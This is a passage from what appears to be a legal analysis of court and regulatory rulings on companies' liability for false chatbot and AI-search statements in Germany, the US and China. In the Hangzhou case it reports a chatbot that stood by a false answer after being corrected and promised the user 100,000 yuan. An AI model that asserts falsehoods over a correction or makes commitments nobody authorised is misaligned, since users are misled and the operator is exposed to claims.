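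This finding gives companies more guidance than the Air Canada ruling, in which the tribunal found carelessness without describing what care would have looked like. A clinic can list the questions that patients are most likely to ask and that would matter most if answered wrongly, test the chatbot on them in various wordings, and correct its answers or block those topics before releasing it to the public. The law firm Härting objects in *A chatbot gone astray* that companies can hardly foresee every answer and will often discover a violation only when the chatbot commits it. That is true in general, but a question about a surgeon's qualifications is among the easiest to predict. The fallback finding would have been much harder to reach if the chatbot had invented an answer to a question that nobody was likely to ask.

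The court also did not need this finding to reach its result, so another court could agree with the injunction but reject the court's view of what Aesthetify should have foreseen. The finding would matter most in a claim for damages. DLA Piper suggests that the German and Canadian decisions may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That fairly describes the German injunction, but a patient claiming compensation would usually have to prove fault, and could cite the fallback finding in support.

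### Whether customers distrust chatbots

A misleading statement is unlawful in Germany only if it could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers could not do this, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would check the directors' accurate profiles on the same website.

The court saw no basis for assuming such caution. It said that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It added that Aesthetify would surely not have installed a chatbot that it expected its customers to distrust.

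The judges cited no survey or experiment for their view of consumers, and their inference from the chatbot's installation is doubtful, since a company may install one just to save staff time. But the legal threshold is low. A direct answer about a doctor's qualifications, followed by an offer of an appointment, could plausibly influence some patients even if others would check. The company did not rely on a warning beside the chatbot, so the court did not decide what effect a prominent disclaimer would have, which was also left undecided in the Air Canada case.

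### From repair to control

After the warning letter, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by adding a prompt instruction and a keyword filter. The court relied heavily on this fix and took it as proof that the company had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. The judges also used it to answer the argument about autonomy and, in their fallback finding, to show that Aesthetify could reasonably have prevented the answers before launch.

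The repair is good evidence that the company could restrict a topic once it knew of a problem, but weaker evidence that it could control what the chatbot said on subjects nobody had thought about. Even on this subject the control was crude, because a filter that removes "Facharzt" might not stop a chatbot from making the same claim in other words, and it may also block true statements about doctors who hold the title.

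US law limits the use of such evidence. If someone takes a measure after an injury or other harm, and taking it earlier would have made the harm less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the opposing party from using the measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. A court may admit it for another purpose, such as proving control or the feasibility of precautions if the defendant disputes them. The committee that drafted the rule explained that a repair is not an admission of fault, because people also make repairs after pure accidents, and that the law should not discourage them from making things safer.

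A US judge applying the rule could have admitted Aesthetify's repair as evidence of control, because the company denied controlling the chatbot's individual answers. The fallback finding comes closer to the inference the rule forbids, since the judges concluded from the easy repair in April 2025 that the company had a duty to take the same step earlier. Rule 407 could have let the association use the repair to show that the precaution was feasible if Aesthetify had disputed this, but the association would have needed other evidence of carelessness. It had such evidence, since the importance of specialist titles to patients and the company's own advertising supported the finding that the question was foreseeable, regardless of what happened after the letter.

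American defendants can often keep a repair out of evidence by conceding that they had control. A company whose main defence is that its chatbot acted autonomously would give up that defence by conceding control.

German civil procedure has no equivalent of Rule 407, and professional judges weigh the evidence freely. The Hamm ruling is unlikely to deter many repairs, because a company that leaves a faulty chatbot running after a warning letter risks further violations. But it may make companies more guarded about describing their repairs in letters to an opponent, like the one Aesthetify sent on April 23.

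A harder case would involve a clinic that rents a chatbot whose prompt and filters only the supplier can change. The clinic could control it only by switching it off. If that is enough to count as control, every business with a chatbot on its website has control, and evidence of a repair adds nothing. If it is not enough, a company could improve its legal position by buying a product that it cannot correct. The judges did not have to decide this, but the court's emphasis on who sets the system in motion supports treating the ability to switch it off as enough, which also avoids rewarding companies for giving up control.

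### Leading questions and the appeal

The judges expressly left open whether a different rule applies when a user provokes a false answer with a tendentious question. They found the three questions to Aesthetify's chatbot neither tendentious nor suggestive. This is easy to accept for the first and third, which only asked whether the directors were specialists. The second asked which specialist title the two men held, which assumed that they had one, but the chatbot had just told the visitor that they did.

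The court made this reservation while discussing what Aesthetify should have prevented, so it is unclear whether a manipulative question would only excuse a company for not foreseeing the answer, or would mean that the answer was no longer the company's conduct. A Munich court took the second approach in a 2025 copyright case. It accepted that control over a language model's output can pass to a user who provokes that output, though simple prompts are not enough.

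The Federal Court of Justice could settle some of these points. According to Klingebiel, the Hamm court allowed an appeal because it considered the attribution of false chatbot statements particularly significant. Eckert, in the same article, expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion under their own unfair competition law. Reports differ on whether Aesthetify has appealed. DLA Piper wrote in mid-June 2026 that the case "remains on appeal", while CMS mentioned only the permission to appeal. By early December, no appeal had been publicly confirmed. The dispute over the before-and-after pictures took eleven months to go from a judgment in Hamm to one from the Federal Court, and at that pace a ruling on the chatbot would come in about April 2027.

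Trade publications have not waited for the outcome. In the summer, *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026), an article in the German dental magazine ZWP, advised practices that statements made by a company's AI are the company's own. In November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article on a financial news site, presented the judgment as a warning to insurance brokers. Neither article is evidence that a dentist or broker has changed a chatbot because of the ruling.

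## False statements in Google's AI search summaries

Aesthetify's chatbot misinformed its users. A generative system can also harm people who have never used it by giving others false information about them. On May 28, 2026, sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, LG München I forbade Google to claim in its AI search summaries that two publishers ran subscription scams (case 26 O 869/26).

The false statements appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. A generative model condenses several web pages into one answer, with links to them. It produces a new summary for each search, so two people who enter the same words may see different ones.

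### From the first search to the injunction

One of the publishers is a Munich company with twelve imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam".

On January 20, 2026, a search for the two terms together produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A search on January 26 produced a similar answer. Between them, the overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, demanding payment twice and changing names to avoid identification. The source they linked to was a law firm's warning about a different company.

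The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on February 2, also by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. On February 10 the search still produced much the same text. Google asked for more information on February 24. Later overviews differed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court heard the case on April 23 and ruled five weeks later.

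Google argued that an injunction was no longer needed because the overviews had improved. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking and nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not repeat the same accusations. A company will find it hard to give that assurance when its system writes every answer from scratch.

### What the interim ruling settled

The publishers had asked for interim relief, so the judges had to decide only what was probably true. They accepted an affidavit that the publishers had no connection with the companies in the law firm's warning, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. The more damaging accusations included ignoring customers' letters and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Google had to show that these accusations were probably true, because German law places that burden on anyone who spreads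 factual claims that seriously harm another's reputation.

Google cited angry customer reviews on rating sites. The court held that reviews by unknown users did not prove what had happened, and treated the accusations as untrue for these proceedings. In a full trial, Google could look for the reviewers and call them as witnesses, and might prove some of the complaints about customer service. The false connection with other companies would be much harder to defend.

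The publishers would have to bring a full action to obtain damages or a retraction. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, the last court that can hear an interim case under German procedure. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore rule on AI Overviews only in a full action, although it might address related questions if the clinic case reaches it.

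### A list of links and a statement of one's own

A German court can order a person to stop violating someone's rights if that person caused the violation directly or knowingly contributed to another person's violation. But a contributor is usually liable only if they breached a duty to check.

German law treats a search engine that lists links as a contributor to violations on the pages it lists. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that such a search engine has to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation, and gave two reasons. First, people could not make sense of the internet without search engines, so a general duty to check every page might endanger a service that society needs. Second, the operator has no contact with the pages' authors and usually cannot investigate whether what they wrote is true.

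In the 2013 autocomplete ruling that Aesthetify also cited, the Federal Court treated the suggested search terms as Google's own content because Google's program had combined the words. It still held Google responsible only once the company knew of a possible violation. Google could therefore hope for lenient treatment even if the court regarded an overview as more than a list.

An operator loses this protection if it adopts other people's content as its own. Courts ask whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content, and the Federal Court has told them to be cautious about finding that it had. Google argued that an overview only displays other people's information automatically. LG München I rejected this argument for three main reasons.

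The overviews answered the search with a "yes", summarised the supposed evidence, listed the typical features of the scam and advised readers what to do, a structure that none of the linked pages had. The judges also noted that only Google could influence the algorithms behind the text. That reason alone would make Google responsible for every overview, even one that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake. The law firm Grünecker objected in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that search engines have always organised information automatically, and doubted that putting the result into sentences should be enough to make it the operator's own.

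The judges gave the most weight to the fact that no source contained Google's claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused the publishers of frequently changing their names, and the law firm's article did not mention the publishers at all. Google therefore could not have been passing on someone else's accusation. This reasoning is the most convincing part of the judgment. The court also banned accusations that might have had some basis in customer reviews, because it held that Google had adopted them by rewording them.

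The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages over a statement those pages did not contain. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false overview that took some investigation to disprove. This is a good reason to make Google investigate complaints, but it does not show that Google should be liable before anyone complains. The argument is also much weaker where a linked page did make the false claim, because the victim can then sue the page's owner.

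The court added that the Federal Court's reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. People can find their way around the internet with a list of links, so they do not need an overview. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. At the hearing Google said that liability would make AI search impossible, but it gave no evidence.

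European legislation did not change the result. The Digital Services Act protects companies that store other people's content, but Google was doing more than that here. The court found that the AI Act left the publishers' existing remedies in place and added only the option of complaining to a supervisory authority. It therefore decided the case under general provisions of the German Civil Code.

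The judges left open whether a duty to check an overview arises only once someone has reported a possible violation. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thought the part of the ruling about this duty might matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. A company can accept responsibility for its overviews if it has time to correct them after a complaint, but it would need a very different system if each false sentence were unlawful from the moment it appeared.

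### Why the links did not protect Google

Google also argued that the links show users that an overview is based on other people's pages, and its lawyers said at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the worst accusations did not appear on the linked pages. It also held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have found the truth through further research.

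The judges relied on German cases about people who read only headlines. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The judges found that an overview is just as self-contained. These overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable, although users could open a box with further explanations by clicking a three-dot symbol. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. The Hamm court had made a similar argument about Aesthetify's chatbot.

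The comparison with headlines is persuasive when readers have no reason to doubt the answer. A company that puts a clear warning in the overview itself might be able to argue that the comparison does not apply, because the judges mentioned the absence of one. But a general warning would do little to help readers identify the false sentence, and the name of the business would still appear beside the word "scam".

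The court classed the general charge of dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when the speaker cannot justify them, but the court banned this one because it rested on a false connection with other companies. It also gave Google's freedom of speech little weight, reasoning that an algorithm had produced the text and that the text expressed no one's conviction. Google is thus responsible for the overview as its own statement but has less protection than a journalist who wrote the same sentence. The two positions are compatible, since Google can control a system without believing what it produces, but together they make publishing machine-generated opinions legally riskier than publishing those of a person.

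### The two claims the publishers lost

The court refused to ban two of the statements on the publishers' list. One was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection company. The judges did not think this factual claim was damaging enough to require Google to prove it, so the publishers had to show that it was false. Their affidavit did not mention the claim.

The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that sentence. Readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, but the court held that it could not forbid an opinion they might form.

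Because of these two defeats, Google has to pay 80 percent of the court fees and of the publishers' legal costs. Each publisher pays 10 percent of the court fees and of Google's legal costs. One more sentence in the affidavit might have prevented the first defeat, which shows how much can depend on preparation in a fast procedure.

### Other German rulings

Two German courts had dealt with similar questions in September 2025. In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons sought an interim injunction over an overview about penis enlargement under competition law, which forbids a dominant company from unfairly obstructing other businesses. According to PPC Land, the judges thought it "entirely possible" that a false overview could amount to such obstruction, partly because people who read an overview click on fewer links. They dismissed the application because they found the text was not false when read as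 a whole. Their remarks on liability were therefore not needed to decide the case, and they support later claimants less than the Munich injunction does.

The Hamburg case concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Grok had claimed that taxpayers' money financed Campact, a German campaign organisation. The Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI on September 23, 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because Grok had posted the claim under its own account, it was harder for xAI than for Google to present itself as merely directing users to other people's pages.

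In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Giovanni Vetrugno, who teaches private law in Milan, grouped the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions together as "convergence". That grouping leaves out a contrary ruling by LG Berlin II (2026), which rejected a perfume distributor's application on June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. The distributor complained that Google's AI had answered requests for cheap imitations of famous perfumes by naming the brands and listing sellers of the imitations. The judges regarded the summaries as merely a new format for search results. In their view, an attentive user does not expect Google to create its own content, and Google does not determine the content of the summaries, because that depends on what other people have published.

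Trademark law explains part of the difference. The distributor had to show that Google was using the brands in its own advertising or other commercial communication, which is harder than showing that Google made a statement. The Berlin case also did not depend on a fact that the AI had invented, so the strongest reason in the Munich judgment did not apply. But the two courts disagree about how ordinary users understand an overview and how much influence Google has over it. Neither cited a survey of users. Even if a higher court accepted both results, it might still have to choose between these views.

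*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the next known ruling on Google after the Munich ruling, an order that the regional court in Aachen issued on September 24, 2026. A doctor had learned on August 28 that Google's AI Mode, a search function that answers in longer texts, was attributing to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would do nothing. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed.

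The Aachen court expressly relied on the Munich judgment although it was not bound by it, which is good evidence that a standard is emerging. The judges also remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. But Google had again ignored two complaints, so this case also left open whether Google would have been liable without them. Pfitzer, writing in mid-October, mentioned no decision on Google's appeal in the Munich case.

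### Victims who relied on nothing

Moffatt had to prove that they had trusted Air Canada's chatbot, that this was reasonable and that it had cost them money. The publishers and the doctor could not have proved any of this, because they knew that the statements about them were false. They complained that other people might believe the statements.

A customer who reads a warning can avoid a loss by checking the statement, but a publisher harmed by a false statement cannot protect itself this way because the warning appears on someone else's screen. The publisher has also usually not accepted any terms in which the AI company disclaims responsibility. In the publisher's case, a warning can help the company only if it makes readers less likely to believe the statement, or perhaps as evidence that the company was careful.

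Proving a loss is also harder for the victim. Moffatt had two tickets and a fare to compare them with, whereas a publisher rarely learns who read an overview and then bought a book elsewhere. The Munich judgment does not identify any customer put off by the overviews, but the publishers did not need one to obtain an injunction.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The difficulty of proving belief, fault and loss decided *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a news site on the same subject, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. The real lawsuit had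 nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the summary was false and did not publish it.

Walters sued for damages, and on May 19, 2025, a state trial judge dismissed the claim without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.

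The judge also found no evidence of fault. OpenAI had described its efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. The judge ruled that releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes is not negligent in itself. Walters had also suffered no loss that the court could compensate.

The Munich publishers did not have to prove fault or loss, because they wanted an injunction. American courts are much more reluctant than German ones to forbid statements before a trial, so an American claimant usually has to meet the requirements for damages. Only the courts' treatment of warnings suggests a real disagreement about AI, and even that depends partly on the facts. Riehl, a journalist, had the real complaint and had just seen a message from ChatGPT that it could not read the document. Someone who searches for a shop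 on Google has no similar reason to doubt the summary. A Chinese court has also given weight to a developer's warnings, but the chatbot's user brought that claim.

*Walters* is a trial court ruling and does not bind other courts. Two comparable American disputes ended without a ruling on whether the company was liable for its AI's statements. Microsoft's Bing search engine confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace specialist, with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent his claim against Microsoft to private arbitration under the company's terms of service. In August 2025 Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol.

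A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is closer to the Munich case. The company sued Google in 2025 over false statements in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general was suing it, and alleged that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. If the company can prove those cancellations, Google cannot argue, as OpenAI did, that the only known reader disbelieved the statement and that nobody suffered a loss. The company would still have to prove that Google was at fault, which the German publishers did not have to do.

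## The Chinese ruling that excused a chatbot's maker

OpenAI defeated Mark Walters partly because it had warned its users about errors, even though he was not one of them. A warning should count for more against a user who has seen it. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, dismissed a claim for 9,999 yuan (about US$1,400) by a user, Mr Liang, against the company behind a general-purpose chatbot. Neither side appealed.

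### A campus, a promise and a lawsuit

The fullest account is Song and Wu's (2026) report for the People's Court Daily, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*. Liang accepted the app's user agreement and registered in March 2025. On June 29 he asked the chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

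Liang sued the following month, arguing that the answer had misled him and that the chatbot had promised him compensation. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had incurred costs checking the information and pursuing his claim. The missed chance may have been a sibling's, because Li Jiaohao (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that Liang was asking on a sibling's behalf. The company, whose name the court withheld, had built the language model and ran the app, so it was both developer and deployer.

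Most of what outsiders know about the judges' reasons is second-hand. In February, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons noted in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) that the full judgment was not public, and they relied on a notice the court had posted on WeChat on December 29. In October, Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* still linked to that notice. Reports also differ on some details. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* says the chatbot invented a campus, while Li Jiaohao wrote that it gave the wrong location for the main one. These differences hardly affect the law, but without the judgment nobody outside the case can check how the judges weighed the company's technical evidence.

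### Why the promise bound nobody

A binding promise requires a declaration of intention, a statement by which someone means to take on a legal obligation. The court held that the chatbot could not make one, because under Chinese law only natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations can. The chatbot also could not act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.

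The chatbot's promise could still have counted as the company's own. A ticket machine has no legal personality either, but the railway has to honour the tickets the machine sells. The court therefore considered whether the company had used the chatbot to express its own intention, and found no evidence that it had. The company had also never told users that it would stand by whatever the chatbot generated. A shop that programs its chatbot to offer refunds on certain conditions would be in a different position, because it has chosen the terms in advance.

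The judges added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, since neither common understanding nor business practice gave him grounds to treat randomly generated text as a commitment. This is convincing for an offer of 100,000 yuan made in the middle of an argument, but other invented offers may be easier to believe. Sixth Tone described an earlier case in which an AI system offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the contract.

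The idea that a chatbot is not a separate legal person had worked against Air Canada in Moffatt's case, because he sued over false information and did not need to enforce a promise. Liang's other argument, that the answer had misled him, was closer to Moffatt's.

### Why Liang had to prove fault

In China, as in Germany, product liability does not require fault, whereas a company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was careless. The court classed the chatbot as a service, in line with the government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. According to Song and Wu, it gave four reasons for requiring fault:

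- A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generates is not normally "highly dangerous" in the sense of the Civil Code.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates.
- Liability without fault could overburden providers and hold back the industry.

The name of the Interim Measures is weak support, because regulators wrote them to supervise companies, not to decide who must compensate a misled user. The point about danger concerns a different kind of no-fault liability, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective kettle that isn't highly dangerous. The third reason conflicts with the Hamm judgment, which treated a chatbot's opacity as irrelevant.

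The first reason is the strongest. Xiao, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, explained it in a comment published with Song and Wu's report. A traditional product has a fixed form, function and range of risks, whereas a chatbot responds to open-ended requests with answers that nobody can exactly reproduce. This reasoning applies less well to an AI system with one narrow task.

Xu Wei (2026), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, found Chinese scholars still divided between liability for fault, for presumed fault and without fault. Xu added that product liability would generally apply if generative AI caused harm as part of a physical device such as a humanoid robot. The European Union's new product liability rules, by contrast, treat software itself as a product.

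### The three-part duty of care

Liang claimed a purely economic loss, one that did not result from harm to his person, property or reputation. The court held that causing such a loss is wrongful only if the defendant breached a duty of care. It described three duties and expected their content to change with the technology.

| Duty | What the court required | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Strict review for toxic, harmful or illegal output | The false information about the campus was inaccurate but not prohibited |
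| Warnings | Prominent notice that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where major interests are at stake | The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
| Reliability | The technical measures usual in the industry | The company used retrieval-augmented generation and several layers of safeguards, and had completed the required security filings |

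Retrieval-augmented generation means that software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

Only the first duty requires a particular result. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in another comment on the ruling that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates prohibited content. A provider only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. The Interim Measures support this distinction, because they require effective steps to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct.

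The court may not have followed its own standard for warnings. It called for immediate warnings where major interests are at stake, and a university application could well qualify. Yet it accepted general notices, including one in the interface advising users to treat the content as a reference and check it carefully.

The court expected more from services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, where a bad answer can endanger someone's life or mental health. Their providers must meet higher technical requirements and take special protective measures, according to CTILS. The court did not have to apply this higher duty, because Liang's chatbot mainly wrote texts and looked up information. But people also ask general chatbots about their symptoms, and some confide in them. If the higher duty depends on what users do, it would cover almost every general chatbot,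 but providers could escape it if it depends on how they describe their service.

The court concluded that the company had taken reasonable care. Liang would have lost anyway, because he produced no evidence of a loss. He had noticed the error during the conversation, and the court found that the false answer had not materially influenced any decision about applying. Product liability would not have helped him, since it removes the need to prove fault but not harm. The judges could have dismissed the case for lack of harm alone, so the three duties go well beyond what they needed to decide.

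### Feasibility and the burden on innovation

The court reasoned that checking the accuracy of everything the chatbot generated was not technically feasible. This is a good argument against a duty to approve every answer in advance, but Liang also complained that the chatbot kept insisting on its answer after he told it that it was wrong, even though the university's website could settle the question. The company might have designed it to search again when a user disputes a fact, or to admit uncertainty. The difficulty of checking all output does not show that either change was impractical in June 2025. The published accounts list the measures the company took but not how often they failed on questions like Liang's.

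Judging a company by the industry's usual measures is practical because judges do not have to design software and companies can find out what is expected of them. But if every provider tolerates the same errors, none is careless by this standard and users bear the losses. The court's changing standard can prevent this only if judges raise it when better methods become available. A company that still relies on the measures of June 2025 may already fall short of it.

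Xiao defended the ruling partly on policy grounds, warning that strict liability at an early stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. The concern is reasonable, since a provider with millions of users could face many claims. But the published reasons don't estimate the cost, and most wrong answers cause no loss, so the provider would owe nothing for them even under strict liability. As a compromise, the law could presume fault and let the company prove that it took care. This would help users, who cannot see how a system works. The company in this case would probably still have won, because it had evidence of its precautions.

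### If the chatbot had belonged to the university

The ruling would be harder to defend if the university had put the chatbot on its own admissions page to answer questions about its campuses.

Liang probably still could not have enforced the 100,000 yuan promise, because a university would be unlikely to program its chatbot to bet with applicants. But if the chatbot had told an applicant that documents could arrive a week late, the university would have had more trouble disowning the statement, because the applicant would have had good reason to believe the university had set that rule.

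The feasibility argument would be much weaker if a university ran the chatbot. A university knows where its campuses are and can test its chatbot on them before launch, as the German clinic could have done with its directors' titles. The chatbot would also have a specific purpose, and an inspector could check its answers against a short list of correct ones. A Chinese court might still call it a service, but could reasonably demand much greater accuracy.

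A warning would protect the university less than it protected the company. Xiao advised the public to verify a chatbot's answers elsewhere, but the obvious place to check a claim about a campus is the university itself. If another company had supplied the model, a court would have to consider each party's precautions separately, and might excuse the developer but not the university.

Liang would still have lost, because he discovered the mistake before acting on it. An applicant who missed a deadline because of such a mistake, or paid to travel to a campus that did not exist, would have a much stronger claim.

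### Later Chinese rulings

Ordinary judgments do not bind other Chinese courts, but *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元* (Li Qiuling, 2026) reports that Hangzhou's intermediate court publicised this one in June 2026. The same two courts had also shown that an AI company can lose under a fault standard. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they held a platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement because it let users create and share models that imitated the character Ultraman and did not take the necessary precautions.

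The best-known later ruling on a hallucination went against the provider. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The AI answer said he had been sentenced to three years in prison and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He complained repeatedly, but the claim never completely disappeared. Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable and that liability would be too harsh on a new technology. Courts at two levels found Baidu at fault, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). They ordered a written apology but refused his claims for money, which included 150,000 yuan for lost earnings, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps.

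MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the appeal court did not go as far as strict liability. The court therefore applied the same general standard as the Hangzhou court but reached the opposite result. The facts explain much of the difference, because the statement damaged the lawyer's reputation and Baidu had received complaints about it. But the Nanjing judges also called the provider a producer and publisher of content with a higher duty to review it, according to Securities Times's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*. This position is closer to the Munich court's view of Google's search summaries.

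The two Chinese rulings are compatible if a false criminal record counts as illegal content, for which the Hangzhou court required strict review. The Interim Measures do forbid violating a person's reputation. Published accounts do not say that the Nanjing court cited Liang's case, and both courts could have taken the fault standard directly from the Civil Code.

Other courts have ruled against people who published AI-generated text without checking it. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI system for a video script about a livestreamer's death. The script accused the livestreamer's agency of overwork, and the user had to apologise and pay compensation for publishing it. Such rulings fit Xiao's advice not to trust chatbots blindly, but they do not address what a developer must do.

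On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. Zhong (2026), in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*, quoted a provision on generated content that violates personality rights, which include reputation and privacy. Under it, a provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict every request or check every output in advance. The Hangzhou court had used the same argument, though Zhou's quoted remarks do not mention its ruling. His explanation also suggests an answer to a question the Munich judges left open, which is whether a provider has to act before anyone complains.

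The provision does not cover users who lose money by following a false answer. Liang's case remains the main Chinese guidance for them, and no court is publicly known to have applied the three duties from that case when a user could prove a loss.

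## US orders against companies that oversold their AI

The Hangzhou court excused a chatbot's maker partly because the company had warned users that answers could be wrong. American regulators have pursued companies that oversold their AI, for example by claiming that it worked like a lawyer or was right 98 percent of the time. The regulators do not need a customer who, like Moffatt, lost money on a particular answer, because the advertising itself is the violation.

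### Rules made by settlement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works out case by case what these words require. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The agency need not prove that the statement deceived anyone. It also objects to performance claims that a company lacked adequate evidence for when it made them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

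A company that settles with the agency's staff gives up its right to have a court review the order. If the commissioners accept the agreement, they publish it and invite comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. Other regulators also settle cases, as Italy's competition authority did with the Chinese developer DeepSeek over the company's warnings about hallucinations.

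The civil penalties for breaching an order matter because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) gave the maximum as $16,000 per violation, which the agency has since raised for inflation. More than half of the privacy orders it analysed lasted 20 years.

### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested

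DoNotPay sold Americans an online subscription that helped with consumer problems and produced legal documents, and at one time cost $36 every two months. The company called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website attributed a flattering quotation to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own articles.

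According to the FTC's *Complaint* against DoNotPay, issued in January 2025, the company had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It had not hired lawyers to check the documents or trained its software on a comprehensive, current collection of American law. If a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident, gave an irrelevant stock reply to anything the customer added, and then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations after the owner entered only an email address.

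The State Bar of California had already tried to stop the advertising. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised the bar that the company would no longer call its service a "robot lawyer", but the company still used the phrase in app stores in November 2023.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 members would have paid in a year, and to notify customers who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service works like a lawyer or any other professional without "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or similar evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The company must also keep any test results that contradict its claims. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

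The order restricts what DoNotPay can say about its product, but not the product itself. The company can continue to sell half-page letters if it describes them accurately. The order also does not decide whether DoNotPay is responsible when a customer loses a case because of a bad letter. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they would need another law to bring a claim like Moffatt's.

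### Two accuracy figures

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3 percent and for a time charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They had trained it on abstracts of academic articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

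The FTC's August 2025 *Complaint* against Workado traced the 98.3 percent to the students' test on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose, and the company had not tested the tool on that kind of writing. The students had tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5 percent, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

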